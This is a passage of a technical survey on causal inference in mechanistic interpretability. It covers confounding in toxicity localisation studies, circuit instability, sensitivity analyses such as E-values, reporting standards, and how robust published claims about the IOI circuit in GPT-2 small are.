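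Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, tested whether topic distorts such findings. Two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, completed prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The team used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into three topics. Toxicity ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% across topics for Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini. They then estimated the average indirect effect through each MLP, with and without adjusting for topic.

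Fotouhi and colleagues recorded activations during ordinary runs, without patching, and weighted the prompts so that topic was no longer correlated with the prompts' other features. Their method, entropy balancing, keeps the weights as even as possible while removing these correlations. After the adjustment, the effect on toxicity was spread more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. They conclude that toxicity is less localised than the unadjusted analysis suggests.

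The result is more a warning than a measurement, because Fotouhi and colleagues judged the change from the slope of a curve and did not quantify it. The three topics differ by only about two percentage points in toxicity, so they can cause little confounding, and some of the change may come from the reweighting itself. Positivity is also doubtful, as the team acknowledges, because a prompt completely determines the activations it produces. They compressed prompts and activations to 25 dimensions so that different prompts would overlap, but that overlap comes from the compression, not the model. Patching between toxic and non-toxic prompts on the same topic would avoid the positivity problem. The team also left for later the obvious check of whether switching off the MLPs they had identified reduces toxicity.

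There seems to be no direct replication. *CausalDetox* also addresses confounding by topic, adjusting for a 32-number summary of what the heads' activations have in common. Steering the heads it selected reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than competing methods, but this does not show whether toxicity is localised. If many heads encode toxicity, the summary could also capture toxicity itself, and adjusting for it would then hide heads that matter.

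*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) may not contradict Fotouhi and colleagues, even though it attributes harmful output to a very sparse set of neurons. Its evidence is that intervening on single neurons had no significant effect, while intervening on whole components and layers did. An effect spread thinly over many neurons would produce the same pattern.

### From one set of prompts to another

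Even without confounding, a study's results may apply only to the prompts it used. The effect estimated for each prompt can be correct while the average effect differs between datasets.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. When they patched each connection exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

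They then used a refined version of the approximation to search repeatedly for circuits in three models. They compared the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The last column converts the index into the share of connections that two circuits of equal size would have in common.

| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Shared connections |
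|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement from one dataset | 0.561 | 72% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit needs an index of at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable, and the average is well below that. The order of the rows is odd, because resampling one dataset should disturb a circuit about as much as drawing a new dataset of the same size. The rows may not be fully comparable. For instance, the paraphrasing figure leaves out subject-verb agreement, for which the team wrote no paraphrases.

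Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to the search method. Their gradient-based method produced circuits that overlapped at least as much across resampled datasets. Changes of wording were harder to deal with. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, they doubt that anyone can find one circuit for a whole task.

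However, circuits can differ in structure and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and should produce the target. The team drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Rare words also tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so the team used only lowercase words and matched their lengths to keep these differences from confounding the frequency comparison. Three searches per condition and model produced 75 circuits.

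Makou and colleagues report what they call phantom specialisation in circuits found for different word-frequency bands. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. In the largest model the averages were 0.385 and 0.366, so most of the variation between circuits was unrelated to word frequency. Adding the connections found in only one band to the core shared by all conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

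They also checked that their method could find real specialisation. In small transformers that used different components for two rules, it detected the difference in both structure and function. The main test could still miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Even so, it is better evidence about mechanisms than a Jaccard index, because it tests whether each circuit works on the other prompts.

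The IOI circuit also looks more stable when researchers count heads instead of connections. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested variants in which both names repeat, so discarding the repeated names leaves no answer. New searches on two such variants recovered every component of the original circuit, but the connections overlapped by 92% on one variant and 85% on the other.

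### Claims that apply only to their own prompts

A researcher may reply that a patching result was only meant to apply to the prompts it was measured on. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a patching study of multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", and *MIB* takes nearly the same position. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* also says there is "no prior expectation" that circuits will generalise. On this view, "the effect of L5H5 on IOI" is shorthand for L5H5's average effect on a particular list of sentence pairs.

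This reply answers the confounding objection. The experimenter knows that average exactly, and if nobody says what the activation means, there is no claim about a concept for another concept to confound. But the reply also rules out most of the interesting terms, such as "induction head" and "toxicity neuron", because they name functions that should apply to sentences outside the list. If one study ranks L5H5 second and another ranks it outside the top 26, the two would no longer conflict, and neither result would reveal much about the head's role in the model.

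The concession matters most where people want to control a model. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing an activation may make a model refuse the requests in a test set without making it refuse new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. Wu, Tonin and Cevher report a small case in which an effect failed to carry over to a new input. They took a circuit that pushed the model towards plural verbs on one sentence and patched it on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

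Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would fit the evidence on templates, but it would also make the claim that a circuit covers its task true by definition. Researchers would then need to predict which new prompts belong to the task, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to do so.

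## Sensitivity analysis and what a patching study should report

When epidemiologists cannot check an assumption, they use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how badly it would have to fail before their conclusion changed. In mediation studies, this analysis usually concerns unmeasured confounding of the mediator and the outcome, because a trial can randomize the exposure but seldom the mediator.

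### Putting a size on the confounder

In 2010 VanderWeele published general formulas for the error that an unmeasured confounder U introduces. In the simplest case, U is either present or absent and the exposure is random. The estimated natural direct effect then differs from the true one by

Σₘ γₘ · δₘ · P(M = m | A = a').

Here γₘ is how much U raises the average outcome among exposed people with mediator value m, and δₘ is how much more common U is among exposed than among unexposed people with that value. The total effect has no error, so the indirect effect is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction.

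The formula reproduces the error in the knee surgery example, where walking speed has no effect on quality of life but heart disease affects both. Heart disease lowers quality of life by 20 points at either speed, so γ is −20. After surgery, 80% of slow walkers and 20% of normal-speed walkers have heart disease, because a patient who still walks slowly after surgery probably has some other reason for it. Without surgery, 75% of patients walk slowly and 25% walk at normal speed. Weighting the two heart disease percentages by these proportions gives 65%, while 50% of unoperated patients have heart disease, so the average δ is 0.15. The direct effect is therefore wrong by −20 × 0.15 = −3 points and the indirect effect by +3, which is the false effect that the g-formula produced.

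Researchers who have not recorded heart disease can try a range of values for γ and δ and see which ones would reduce their estimate to zero. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (Zhang and Ding, 2022) objects that such parameters are hard to interpret because the scale of an unmeasured variable is unknown. *MediPFN* (Bo and Hu, 2026) still applies the formula, with a binary confounder, to a new machine-learning estimator of indirect effects.

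Kosuke Imai, Luke Keele and Teppei Yamamoto proposed a method in the same year that needs only one number. In its linear version, the mediator and the outcome follow

M = c₁ + βA + e₁

Y = c₂ + τA + θM + e₂,

and the indirect effect is βθ. The number is ρ, the correlation between the errors e₁ and e₂. If something unmeasured raises both the mediator and the outcome, ρ is positive. The data cannot reveal ρ, but they do determine the indirect effect for each value it might take:

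indirect effect = β · (s_Y / s_M) · [r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))].

Among people with the same exposure, s_M and s_Y are the standard deviations of the mediator and the outcome, and r is the correlation between them. If β · s_Y / s_M is 10 and r is 0.4, the indirect effect is 4 when the error correlation ρ is 0, 2.1 when ρ is 0.2, 0 when ρ is 0.4 and −2.9 when ρ is 0.6. A researcher can then report that the indirect effect is positive as long as ρ is below 0.4.

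It is hard to judge whether a correlation of 0.4 between two errors is plausible, so Zhang and Ding instead measure confounding by the share of variation a confounder explains. They set an upper limit on the share of the remaining variation that it can explain in each of the exposure, the mediator and the outcome. The robustness value is the smallest limit at which a confounder could bring the estimate to zero. If it is 10%, a confounder that explains less than 10% of the remaining variation in each variable cannot bring the estimate to zero.

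### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, avoid linear models altogether. For a yes-or-no outcome, they describe the confounder by two ratios:

- RR_UY is the largest factor by which U can multiply the risk of the outcome among exposed people with the same mediator value.
- RR_AU is the largest factor by which a given value of U can be more common among exposed than among unexposed people with the same mediator value.

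The two ratios combine into a bounding factor:

BF = (RR_AU × RR_UY) / (RR_AU + RR_UY − 1).

On the risk ratio scale, the true direct effect is at least the estimate divided by BF, and the true indirect effect is at most the estimate multiplied by BF. To check whether a confounder could explain away a harmful indirect effect, a researcher needs a lower bound on that effect instead. If we exchange "exposed" and "unexposed" in RR_AU, the same argument shows that the true indirect effect is at least the estimate divided by the resulting BF.

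Suppose a study estimates that an exposure multiplies the risk of disease by 1.5 through the mediator. A confounder could account for the whole effect only if BF reached 1.5. If both ratios have the same value E, this requires E² / (2E − 1) = 1.5, so

E = 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.37.

This is the mediational E-value, which Louisa Smith and VanderWeele introduced in 2019. If both ratios are below 2.37, the confounder cannot reduce the risk ratio of 1.5 to 1. If one ratio is weaker, the other has to be stronger, so a confounder with one ratio of 1.8 needs the other to be at least 4. A confounder with either ratio at 1.5 or less cannot reduce the risk ratio to 1, however large the other ratio is.

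Smith and VanderWeele call their method approximate. RR_AU is the confounder's association with the exposure among people who share a mediator value, whereas researchers like to describe a confounder by its associations with the mediator and the outcome. The association with the exposure is a form of collider bias, and Ding and VanderWeele cite work showing that it is usually, though not always, weaker than the confounder's association with the mediator. An E-value of 2.37 is therefore usually conservative when read as an association with the mediator.

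The E-value depends only on the estimate, so every study with a risk ratio of 1.5 gets 2.37, no matter how well its researchers measured the likely confounders. It becomes informative when researchers compare it with the strength of known risk factors. It also ignores sampling error unless they calculate it for the confidence limit too. Ding and VanderWeele calculate E-values for both the estimate and the limit in a study of a genetic variant that raises the risk of lung cancer, partly by making people smoke more. The direct effect, which bypasses smoking, is a risk ratio of 1.72 with a lower confidence limit of 1.34, which give E-values of 2.83 and 2.02. The indirect effect through smoking is a risk ratio of 1.03, and its confidence interval already includes 1, so no unmeasured confounding is needed to explain it.

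Peña (2021), in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, points out that the most extreme values allowed by the related bounds for total effects may be ones that no confounder could produce. His alternative requires only the highest and lowest risk of the outcome in any group, but its interval always includes "no effect", so it can never rule out a confounder. Statisticians are still refining the bounds for mediation, most recently in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026).

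### Where these tools fit a network

Patching a whole component removes the mediator confounding that all these methods guard against, so δ in the bias formula is zero. If a patch lowers the probability of a toxic answer from 0.30 to 0.20, the risk ratio of 1.5 gives an E-value of 2.37, but there is no confounder whose strength it could measure. Most patching studies also measure logit differences, which can be negative and so do not give risk ratios.

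The tools do fit studies that pick out neurons or features from ordinary runs. Fotouhi and colleagues worried that a prompt's topic confounds the link between a language model's MLPs and toxic output. In the Bloomz model, toxicity ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% across their three topics, a ratio of 1.32. The bounding factor never exceeds the smaller of its two ratios, so these topics could reduce an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 to no lower than about 1.14, however closely they track the MLP's activations. This calculation is rough, because RR_UY should compare prompts with the same exposure and activation, and narrower topics might differ much more. It still gives a more definite answer than the slope of a curve, which Fotouhi and colleagues relied on.

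Patching the selected components is usually better than bounding the confounding. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) tested this on small transformers in which the components that carry an effect were known in advance, and found that activation size was a misleading guide to a component's importance. It scored each method from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the components the method chose and the true ones. Choosing by activation size scored 0.48 and choosing by patching scored 0.80, but the size of that gap is uncertain because the standard errors over five training runs were 0.15 and 0.12. In a simpler system of equations, the scores were 0.39 and 1.00.

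Claims about concepts are harder to defend. Suppose a study uses IOI and ABC prompts and concludes that a head signals the repetition of a name. The head might instead respond to the presence of "Mary" and "John", which appear in every clean prompt and no corrupted one. RR_AU is then infinite and BF equals RR_UY, so the bound shows only that the error is no larger than the influence of those names, which is what the researcher wanted to know.

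### Varying the choices behind a patch

Experimenters choose most of the doubtful inputs in patching, so they can do a sensitivity analysis by changing those choices and rerunning the model. There seems to be no published protocol that covers all the choices in the table below. The table is a proposal that combines methods that exist separately.

| Choice | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
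| Reference state | Noising and denoising | The PIE and the NIE, as the ends of an interval |
| Inserted activation | The matched partner's activation, a resampled one, a mean and zero | Whether the component's sign or rank changes |
| Other patched components | The component alone, and together with those it may depend on | The cross-interaction or the four-point contrast |
| Prompts | At least two kinds of corruption and several templates, including prompts the model gets wrong | The effect for each set as well as the average |
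| Outcome measure | Logit difference and probability, from the same runs | Components whose sign or rank depends on the scale |

The quickest check is whether a claim holds at both ends of the interval between the PIE and the NIE. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements on IOI and ABC prompts, the claim that L10H7 lowers the correct name's score holds at both ends, but the claim that L9H6 raises it does not.

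Trying three kinds of corruption on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with noising and denoising for each, takes 868 runs per clean prompt. These runs take little compute in a small model, but in a large one a researcher would have to limit the full set of checks to the components that a paper names. Measuring the outcome on a second scale requires no extra runs, because both measurements use the same logits.

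The interval covers only two states of the bypass, and the effect in some intermediate state can lie outside it. The curvature bound of Vaidyanathan and colleagues limits how far outside. Suppose a component's effect is known in one state, and the rest of the residual stream then moves by a distance d. If the curvature of the later layers never exceeds K in the region that the runs span, the effect changes by at most K · ‖δ_M‖ · d, where ‖δ_M‖ is the distance that the patch moves the component. The effect therefore keeps its sign as long as

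d < |effect| / (K · ‖δ_M‖).

For example, if the effect is 0.6, ‖δ_M‖ is 2 and K is 0.05, the rest of the stream can move by up to 6 units before the sign could change. This distance is the nearest thing patching has to an E-value, since it measures how much would have to be different before the conclusion could fail. I would not expect it to be very informative in practice,

 because K has to cover the worst direction in a stream with 768 dimensions, including directions that no real prompt uses. A safe value of K may give a distance too small to be useful, and a value estimated from a few sampled points may miss the worst curvature.

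The four-point contrast is more practical, because a head's effect keeps its sign as long as the contrast is smaller than the effect. In the first experiment by Kadu and colleagues on S-Inhibition Heads and Name Movers, the contrasts were usually well below that limit. Some came closer to it in the replication on new prompts. In the worst case, the typical contrast was 6.86% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, or about 44% of a typical effect if the ratio from the first experiment applies. With a contrast that large, the sign of the estimated effect would usually still be correct, but its size would not be reliable.

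### Precise estimates of a chosen quantity

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) is the closest published attempt at a general method. Asiaee asks researchers to state which prompts and interventions their score averages over, and to report a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that stays valid however often they look at the results and whenever they stop. This matters because researchers often watch a patching experiment as it runs and stop when the result looks clear. A researcher who scans many components must also correct for having picked the one with the best result. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of components, so a 5% rate across 144 heads becomes about 0.035% for each.

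Asiaee also tested how much a score depends on the interventions. He simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then checked how often the simplified and original versions agreed after he swapped some internal values between images. One simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%. The choice of outcome measure made no detectable difference under mild swaps. But in a test with a 50% chance of swapping, agreement was 0.67 on one measure and 0.58 on another, and their confidence sequences did not overlap.

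His results on the IOI task show why a precise estimate is not enough. Denoising three Name Mover Heads restored 96% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, and with 2,000 samples the narrower of his two intervals extended only about half a percentage point either side. Yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out the three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The two studies used different replacement activations, but most of the contrast is to be expected, because the clean outputs of these late heads already contain the answer and the model has backup heads that compensate when they are knocked out. The narrow interval is correct for denoising, but it does not measure the effect of removing the heads.

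The method also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee raises negative scores to 0 and lowers scores above 1 to 1. If a patch restores 150% of the gap on one prompt and 50% on another, the average becomes 75% instead of 100%. On any prompt where a head such as L10H7 harms performance, it would score 0, the same as a head that does nothing. The larger limit, which Asiaee acknowledges, is that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not address whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

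### An audit of interpretability papers

In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They chose ten well-known papers, including the IOI study, and one person coded each paper. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six partly discussed such assumptions, and four stated none. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more did so with caveats. The two that distinguished the validation score from the causal claim were both critiques of existing methods, including Makelov and colleagues' study of subspace patching.

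In a larger audit, two people independently assessed 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. The table shows how often they agreed and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
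| Does it include a test that could count against the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of the assumptions. Under the stricter rule, patching papers did better than most. Two of the seven did this, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders.

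Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers. This result was nearly guaranteed because they coded abstracts, which don't contain sections, though Lin and Liu call it their robust finding. Only the ten-paper audit covered the main text, and Lin and Liu say it was too small and selective to estimate how common the problem is. They also argue that the low agreement on assumptions supports their case, since papers with clear statements would be easy to code, but a vague coding scheme would produce the same disagreement.

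Some of the codes are debatable too. The knockout of the Name Movers in the IOI study was a test that could have counted against the study's claims, and its result went against Wang and colleagues, but the audit records no such test. The audit is fair evidence that prominent papers do not set out their assumptions in one place, but weaker evidence that their teams did not test any.

### What to disclose

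Lin and Liu propose that a paper which makes causal claims should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the causal effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what finding would count against it.
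5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Their template for activation patching lists three assumptions: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate dormant circuits, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. A claim to have found a complete circuit needs all three, but the effect of patching one head does not depend on the first. The template leaves out the reference state.

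Kadu and colleagues offer a checklist that is specific to patching:

1. Choose the class of explanations to compare, and the coordinates for describing activations, before using the outputs to adjust either.
2. Record the activations that each patch produces as well as the outputs.
3. Use the same range of replacement activations when comparing different kinds of patch.
4. Before trusting a fitted model, test its predictions on combined patches that someone has actually run.
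5. To claim that an effect carries over, run the four-point contrast, set the margins in advance and measure the numerical noise. If the noise is too large, call the comparison unresolved.
6. Use statistical tests that allow for unequal variances and for runs that share prompts.

Their own data show what can go wrong without these steps. In 105 of 185 runs, patching two layers together seemed to reveal less about some possible interaction than patching them separately. But the separate patches had covered a wider range of activations, and when both kinds used the same range, the count fell to 9. In another analysis, a test for interaction was positive in 26 of 31 cases for the published IOI heads and in none of 28 control cases. But under five other ways of estimating the sampling error, between 8 and 16 of the controls also tested positive.

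Epidemiologists have had a common standard since 2021, when Hopin Lee and colleagues published AGReMA, A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses. The full version has 25 items, and a short form for papers in which mediation is a secondary question has nine.

| Topic | AGReMA | Lin and Liu's norm | Kadu and colleagues' checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect under study | Required | Only the identification strategy | Tested states and margins, for claims that an effect carries over |
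| Diagram of the assumed causes | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Causal assumptions | Required | Required, with evidence for each | The class of explanations considered |
| Sensitivity analysis | Report any that the team did | One of three options for each core assumption | Matched ranges and combined patches |
| Activations produced by the intervention | Not applicable | Not mentioned | Required |

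The most useful AGReMA item for patching studies to adopt is stating the exact effect. For L9H9, the statement might read: "On 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts, replacing the head's output with its ABC activation lowers the logit difference by 0.29, and inserting its IOI activation into the ABC run raises it by 2.58." This is one clause longer than the usual report, and it makes clear that neither number is the head's contribution in general.

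A fixed checklist could also do harm, because passing one can create a false sense of rigour, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They prefer guidelines that researchers debate and revise on a public platform, alongside replications and negative results. Their motivating case is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods made them incomparable. For activation patching, they recommend using several sets of prompts and tracking how the results vary.

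### The objection from usefulness

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering, and an engineer can use a method that works without proving what it estimates. Lin and Liu reply that their norm applies only to papers that use causal language, so an engineering paper can avoid it by describing its results in other terms. This answers the complaint about the work of reporting assumptions, but not the deeper objection that success in practice may be better evidence than a list of assumptions.

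A developer who uses patching to decide which heads to fine-tune can compare the result with fine-tuning other heads. *Specialist Mediators* makes this kind of comparison, training the same number of parameters for each choice of components. If the chosen heads give a better model on new prompts, it hardly matters for this purpose whether their scores were NIEs or PIEs.

The argument depends on being able to observe success. A developer who removes a component because patching linked it to harmful answers can count the harmful answers on test prompts, but not on the prompts that users will write next year. The developer may also want to know whether the behaviour is gone or whether other components could restore it, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The developer can test this by patching the component together with its likely substitutes, which takes some extra runs. Neither noising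 the component alone nor getting a good score on the test prompts is enough to tell.

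## Published claims under varied assumptions

Some published claims about language models hold up when researchers change the reference state, the inserted activation or the prompts, and others do not. This depends largely on how the claim is worded, because the same patching results can support a modest claim but not a stronger one. This section examines four claims, which are that an attention head matters, that a set of components is the circuit for a task, that a model stores a fact in a particular place, and that a model reasons in two steps.

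### "This head matters"

Wang and colleagues reported that patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 causes a large drop in the logit difference, and concluded that these heads "contribute positively to the logit difference". They made similar claims about the other heads in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the noising effect (NIE) and the denoising effect (PIE) of all 26 heads, with 95% confidence intervals. They do not count for how many heads the effect keeps its sign, so the count below is based on their intervals.

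| Noising compared with denoising | Number | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Helps under both | 12 | L5H5, L7H3, L7H9, L8H10, L9H7, L9H9, L10H0, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H9 |
| Harms under both | 3 | L10H7, L11H2, L11H10 |
| Opposite signs | 6 | L0H1, L0H10, L2H2, L8H6, L9H0, L9H6 |
| Helps under noising, no clear effect under denoising | 5 | L3H0, L4H11, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 |

Fifteen heads keep their sign, six reverse it and five have a PIE indistinguishable from zero. Two of these classifications are borderline: L8H6 has a PIE of −0.021 ± 0.020, and the interval for L5H9 just touches zero. The count also relies on 52 intervals at once, and the simplest correction for multiple comparisons makes each interval about two thirds wider. L5H5, L8H6 and L11H9 then have no clear effect under denoising, which leaves 13 heads that keep their sign, five that reverse it and eight with no clear effect.

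Most of the reversals are small. Only L9H6 and L0H1 have effects larger than 0.1 in both directions. L8H6 counts as a reversal, but its change in size is more important. It has the largest noising effect of all 144 heads and almost no denoising effect.

The rank of a head's effect is less stable than its sign. Noising puts 19 of the circuit's heads in its top 26 and denoising puts 14 in its own, but only ten are in both. The three harmful heads are near the bottom of both rankings, so ranking by absolute effect size would also find them. Including those three, about half of the circuit is easy to find with either kind of patch.

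Replacing L9H6's output in a normal run improves the model's performance, which is the clearest conflict with the original claim. Wang and colleagues measured a narrower effect. They replaced only the part of L9H6's output that reaches the logits without passing through another head, whereas ordinary noising also lets later heads respond. Both results can be right, because L9H6 writes the correct name to the output, as its attention pattern and the copying test also suggest, but does not improve the model's overall performance.

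"Interpretability in the Wild" also makes a claim that the evidence supports less well, that the Backup Name Mover Heads "do not normally move the IO token to the output", where IO means the indirect object. Three backup heads that behave like Name Movers (L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) have noising effects between 0.11 and 0.18 when the rest of the model is intact, compared with 0.294 for L9H9, a main Name Mover. These three heads therefore seem to do part of the work of moving the IO token even when no other head has been knocked out.

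These figures are averages, and an effect's sign can differ from one sentence to the next. The interval for L9H9's noising effect implies a standard deviation of about 0.60 across prompt pairs, twice the mean. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, noising L9H9 raises the logit difference on about three sentences in ten.

The claim "noising this head changes the average logit difference on these prompts" is therefore true of all 26 heads, even with the wider intervals. But the claim is weak, because 1,000 prompt pairs are enough to detect an effect as small as L9H0's 0.024. The claim "this head helps" can safely be made for at most 12 heads.

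### "This is the circuit"

Wang and colleagues described their 26 heads as "a circuit in GPT-2 small that implements IOI", but later researchers usually write "the IOI circuit". The main evidence that the circuit performs the task is its faithfulness score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated that score with other reasonable methodological choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

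| Choice | Original study | Alternative | Score under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads outside the circuit | Connections outside the circuit | Substantially higher |
| Inserted activation | Mean over ABC prompts | Activation from a single ABC prompt | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Token positions | Keep each head only at its listed positions | Ignore positions | Lower |
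| Size of the set of ABC prompts | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Averaging | Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did. Others scored below 0%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

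The order of averaging can greatly change the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, for a score of 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate this second average. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They also found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit can match the model on average and still differ from it on many prompts.

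The test prompts also affect the score. Faithfulness was higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", with John as the subject in both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for circuits found on one kind of IOI sentence and tested on others. Circuits found on sentences that name Mary first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences that name John first. Circuits from three other kinds of sentence also scored 0.37 to 0.45 higher when John came first. A faithfulness score therefore partly reflects how easy the test sentences are for any circuit.

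Another choice is how many of the circuit's connections to keep. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the connections that a search had selected with keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved. On their copying task, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But on IOI, Miller and colleagues found that keeping only the selected connections gave the higher score. The two studies used different measures, but extra connections can plausibly raise or lower a score, since some carry useful information and others carry the output of heads that harm performance.

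Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit without a specified ablation and metric. They show this with a compiled Tracr model that computes the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One connection in this model carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection, whereas resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave it out. An earlier benchmark had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit and resampling to search for it, and all three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When the same ablation was used for both, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

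Neither answer is wrong, because "the circuit for IOI" could mean only the components that determine which name the model produces, or it could also include those that make the model produce a name at all.

### Formal tests of a circuit

Researchers can also specify in advance what a perfect circuit would have to do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

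- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection should do more damage than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

Two compiled circuits passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, the induction circuit passed two and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, both in GPT-2 small, passed none.

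A circuit can fail the equivalence test while performing almost as well as the full model, because the test counts how often the circuit falls short and ignores by how much. A circuit that was 0.01 logits worse on every prompt would fail. Shi and colleagues therefore added looser tests that compare the circuits with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's, made little difference to faithfulness. The published circuits clearly contain important parts of the model, but smaller circuits would do about as well.

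Wang and colleagues had already run their own demanding test, which they called completeness. If a circuit includes everything that the model uses, removing the same heads from both should have the same effect. The results agreed well when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the Name Movers. But when they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to the removed set, they found sets for which the logit differences of the circuit and the model were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

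They also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the early heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the published circuit came within 0.46. On faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better explanation, although it leaves out heads that the model uses. Random knockouts revealed its incompleteness more easily than that of the published circuit, but both circuits did about equally badly in the worst-case search.

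### More than one circuit

Calling a circuit "the" circuit also implies that no other would do as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to list every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. They then looked for ways to assign a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron that fitted its activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

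Starting from an algorithm did not lead to a unique explanation. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues found both algorithms in the same network, with 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons so that every swap of internal values had the predicted effect. The number of explanations grew with network size and fell as the network learned more tasks at once, up to about four tasks. They acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, which learn far more tasks.

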